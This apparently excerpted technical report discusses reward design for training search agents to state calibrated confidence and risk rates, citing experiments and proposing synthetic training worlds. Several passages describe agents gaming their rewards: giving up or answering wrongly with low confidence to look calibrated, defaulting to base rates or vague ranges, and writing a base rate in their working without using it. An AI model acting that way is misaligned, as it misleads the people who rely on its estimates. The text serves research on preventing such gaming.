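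Some proper scoring rules don't work here, such as the logarithmic score. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and its penalty has no limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

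Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which needed two particular paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, with similar accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). A separate calibrator, a second model trained to assess the first one's answers, did nearly as well on familiar questions, reducing the error to 0.07.

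### Keeping the agent from giving up

The reward from Damani and colleagues worked less well for agents that search. An answer given with zero confidence gets a reward of 0 whether it is right or wrong. On a hard question with a 20% chance of success, an agent that tries and honestly reports 20% confidence averages only 0.2² = 0.04 more than one that gives up. If the developer multiplies the Brier term by one-third, the average for trying rises to 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.8)/3, or about 0.15.

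Xuan and colleagues tried both versions, along with a "margin-separated" reward that guarantees every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

right answer: 1 + a[1 − (1 − q)²]

wrong answer: −bq²

Here a and b are positive weights that the developer chooses. The table gives accuracy and calibration error on Natural Questions for agents that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

| Model | Correctness only | Brier term, full weight | Brier term, one-third | Margin-separated |
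|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1%, 0.528 | 22.3%, 0.091 | 44.5%, 0.307 | 45.5%, 0.303 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7%, 0.452 | 28.5%, 0.115 | 44.2%, 0.274 | 45.5%, 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1%, 0.363 | 65.2%, 0.221 | 67.7%, 0.281 | 69.3%, 0.238 |

With the full Brier term, the two smaller agents became well calibrated largely by giving wrong answers with low confidence. The margin-separated reward avoided this. It also reduced the 3B agent's calibration error from 0.610 to 0.192 on SimpleQA, a set of questions it hadn't trained on. The agents remained better calibrated when they switched to live web search. Still, an error of 0.3 means confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average. All three models are also small by current standards, with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

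The margin-separated reward favours honest confidence only if its two weights are equal. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p{1 + a[1 − (1 − q)²]} − (1 − p)bq²

Its slope with respect to q is 2pa(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)bq. Setting this to zero gives the confidence that earns the most:

q = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

For any p between 0 and 1, this equals p only when a = b. An agent with a 50% chance of being right does best to claim 67% if a is twice b, and 33% if b is twice a. Xuan and colleagues don't report the weights they used, so it's unclear whether their reward favoured honest claims or claims skewed in one direction.

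With equal weights, the margin-separated reward is 1 + a times the reward with a reduced Brier term. A weight of a = 1/2 corresponds exactly to the one-third version, which may be why the two gave such similar results for the smaller models. A developer can therefore use the simpler formula, with a Brier weight below 1, instead of choosing two weights.

### Rewards from replayed news

In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to both search and forecast. They used the same 1,028 Forecast-Dojo events as in the imitation experiment. The agent searched the news available at each past date, gave a probability for every outcome, and received the negative of its Brier score as a reward. One event could provide several training examples, because forecasts from different dates were all scored against the same outcome.

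Training improved the Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626 and accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Training on only one date per event improved the Brier score less, to 0.668. On FutureX, another forecasting test, full training improved the Brier score from 0.612 to 0.528. A full run took about 62 hours on 136 high-end chips, or roughly 8,400 chip-hours, which is far more computing than writing a better prompt requires.

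To check what the agent had learned, the researchers saved the articles that the trained and untrained agents had found, then had several models forecast from them without searching. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles, while giving the same model the trained agent's articles instead of the untrained agent's improved its forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better evidence. The trained model was ahead by 0.035 even without any articles, so some of what it learned was simply to give more sensible probabilities.

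Training on pages someone else collected may not prepare an agent to search. For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained the same model on 52,183 questions with articles already attached. When this version had to search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score worsened to 0.765 on the Forecast-Dojo events but improved on FutureX.

AlphaBet's training method, GRPO, generates several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For small risks, this makes a large difference to which probability is rewarded most. Suppose a harm has a 10% chance and the agent's answers cluster around 10%. If the harm doesn't happen, the answers' Brier scores differ very little, so dividing by their small spread enlarges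 the update. If the harm happens, the scores differ nine times as much, so the division shrinks the update. In effect, the agent trains as if the odds of harm were 1 to 81 instead of 1 to 9, and it learns to move towards 1.2%.

The division would teach an agent to overcorrect, and it did make AlphaBet's forecasts too extreme. In runs that used a logarithmic reward, the Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, while accuracy was similar. The main version of AlphaBet leaves the division out.

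The logarithmic reward can also favour calling every very rare danger impossible, because developers often treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to avoid infinite penalties. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, an agent that says zero loses no more when the harm happens than an agent that says 1 in 10,000, and it scores slightly better when the harm doesn't happen.

### Changing internal activity

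Activation steering changes a model's internal activity as it answers, without retraining it. *CogBias* gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged a mental shortcut or warned against it. It averaged the differences in activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, v, associated with the bias. It then replaced the activity h at a chosen layer with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change.

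Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but the choice of direction may have mattered little, because learned directions cut bias by only 1.6% more than random ones. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked almost as well on the others. Steering Qwen against judgment biases lowered its average score on 25 other tests by 19 percentage points, while Llama lost less than 1 point. Directions learned from one model didn't transfer to the other.

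The study also left out the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is the human bias most similar to an agent's mistake when it reads ten robbery stories and overestimates the risk of robbery. For now, steering is a poor choice for correcting risk estimates.

### Scoring a rate

The confidence rewards require an answer that is either right or wrong, and an estimate like "1 in 10,000" is rarely exactly right. If a developer accepted any range that contains the true rate, the agent could always succeed by answering "between 1 in 10 and 1 in a billion". Rewarding the agent based on what happens to a single visitor would be far too slow, because at that rate 9,999 of every 10,000 visits would end without an attack.

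Squared logarithmic error is also a bad reward, although logarithmic error works well for testing an agent. In the earlier case, the risk is probably 1 in 100,000 but has a 10% chance of being 1 in 1,000, so its average is about 1 in 9,200. The answer with the smallest expected squared error comes from averaging the logarithms instead, which gives about 1 in 63,000. An agent trained on this reward would learn to understate a risk whenever it was unsure.

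One solution is to ask for several probabilities instead of one rate. The agent states how likely it is that the rate is above 1 in 300, above 1 in 3,000, and so on, and the software adds up the squared errors. Each part is an ordinary Brier score, so honest probabilities still earn the best expected total. Here is how four agents would score if the true rate were 1 in 10,000:

| Agent's belief | Above 1 in 300 | Above 1 in 3,000 | Above 1 in 30,000 | Above 1 in 300,000 | Penalty |
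|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | No | No | Yes | Yes | |
| About 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 10% | 95% | 100% | 0.01 |
| About 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.82 |
| About 1 in 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.82 |
| Almost anything | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.40 |

A tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate receive the same penalty, and a vague answer receives a penalty between that and the one for an accurate answer. Xu and colleagues list a standard score, the continuous ranked probability score, which is equivalent to using a threshold at every possible value. Software can also calculate the average rate from the agent's probabilities, which avoids the understatement in the squared-error example. The developer should use the same wide set of thresholds for every question, or the agent may learn that the truth is usually near the middle of the set.

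If nobody knows the true rate, the thresholds can refer to a count that an official body will publish later, such as "Will the police record more than 100 attacks on visitors this year?" The developer can replay past years, as Forecast-Dojo replays past events. But the agent will then learn to predict recorded attacks, so it still has to allow for attacks that victims don't report.

Forecast-Dojo itself would be a poor source of such questions. Ye and colleagues removed events whose outcome was already nearly certain according to market odds, which excludes most rare harms that didn't happen. Forecast-Dojo's archive also consists of news instead of official tables.

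### One training example

Invented worlds like those used for testing can also supply training examples. Suppose a program creates a resort with 500,000 visits and 50 violent attacks in a year. Its publication filter turns 60% of the attacks into news stories and one in 50,000 peaceful visits into a forum post. The agent can therefore find accounts of 30 attacks and about 10 peaceful visits. The program also adds a police page, a tourist board page, an out-of-date page with the wrong number of visits, and ten follow-up articles about the same attacks. The agent must then answer the question "Is this resort dangerous?"

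For fine-tuning, the program can write out a worked solution:

> The question is how often visitors suffer a violent attack, per visit. Police recorded 50 attacks this year, and the tourist board counted 500,000 visits, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. If newspapers cover 40% to 80% of attacks, about 20 to 40 should appear in the news. The 40 articles found describe 30 different attacks, which is within that range, so the estimate stays at about 1 in 10,000 per visit.

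The solution must use only what the agent has read. If the agent's searches missed the police page, the solution should give a wider range based on the news stories and the likely reporting probability. In reinforcement learning, the agent does its own searches, and the program scores the agent's probabilities for the four thresholds.

One world would teach the agent very little, because it could memorize that 30 stories mean 1 in 10,000. The program should therefore create related worlds, each with 500,000 visits, in which that shortcut fails:

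| World | Harms this year | Share published | Events in the news | Correct answer | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated alarm | 50 attacks | 60% | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | Many stories can come from a small risk |
| Justified alarm | 500 attacks | 6% | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | The same stories can come from a larger one |
| Quiet danger | 250 gas poisonings | 0.8% | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | Little coverage doesn't mean safety |
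| Recent change | 400 attacks, up from 50 | 60% | 240 | 1 in 1,250 | An old base rate can be wrong |

In the first two worlds, the program can use the same 30 stories and change only the police count. The agent can't tell the worlds apart by how alarming the stories are, so it has to look up the rate. In the last world, the police page shows only the previous year's 50 attacks. The agent has to notice that 240 reported attacks can't come from a total of 50, and that 60% coverage implies a total of about 400.

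### How training can go wrong

The most dangerous failure would be for the agent to learn that alarming reports are always exaggerated. If nearly every training question concerns a minor danger with heavy coverage, the agent can score well by following this rule. Suppose an agent always answers "about 1 in 10,000" without looking anything up. If 95% of its questions come from the exaggerated-alarm world and 5% from the justified-alarm world, its average penalty is 0.05. If the two are equally common, its average penalty is 0.41. For quiet dangers, news coverage alone would make the estimate too low, so the agent must raise it. The developer should include enough of these that neither raising nor lowering the estimate is usually right.

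Xu and colleagues warn that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage a similar shortcut, in which a model gives the base rate every time and ignores the details of the case. This would be more accurate than relying on headlines, but it would miss real changes in risk, such as those caused by a police strike or a faulty batch of a drug.

An agent may also learn to rely on vague ranges. The penalty for a vague answer is about half that for a confident mistake, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to find the official pages may score best by staying vague. Such an agent can appear well calibrated. The 3B agent trained with the full Brier term had the lowest calibration error of any version on Natural Questions, yet it answered only half as many questions correctly as the agent rewarded for correctness alone. *UCPO* (2026) addresses related problems in rewards for uncertainty by scaling the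 rewards for certain and uncertain answers separately. A simpler precaution is to check how wide the agent's ranges are in worlds where it had both the count and the denominator. A wide range is unjustified there, although it may be the right answer when one of them is missing.

An agent may also cite the base rate without using it, which is harder to notice. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar problem in the model that had learned from users' true choices. Its internal activity contained more information about a user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. When the researchers replaced its internal beliefs with those of the Bayesian imitator, its recommendations improved but still didn't match the imitator's. So the model needed to learn to act on its beliefs as well as to form better ones.

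To test whether an agent's estimate depends on the base rate in its written working, the developer can change that rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and let the agent finish the answer. If the reports would support either rate, the final estimate should rise about tenfold. If it hardly changes, the agent wasn't using the base rate it wrote down. The developer could prevent this by having software calculate the final figure from the agent's written quantities, though the agent could still choose those quantities to fit an answer it had already chosen.

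Finally, the skill may not transfer to new kinds of questions. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 on similar questions but 0.21 on six other sets, though this was still much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training. In a separate experiment on mathematics, they first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but noticeably lowered accuracy on other subjects, perhaps because the fine-tuning overwrote some of the model's earlier training.

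Invented resorts are also much tidier than the web, and crime is only one kind of danger. A developer should therefore keep whole types of hazard out of training, for example by training on crime and accidents and testing on drugs and investments. Investments are an especially good test because sellers' pages make them look safer than they are. An agent that has learned only to discount alarming pages will make its estimates of investment risk worse.
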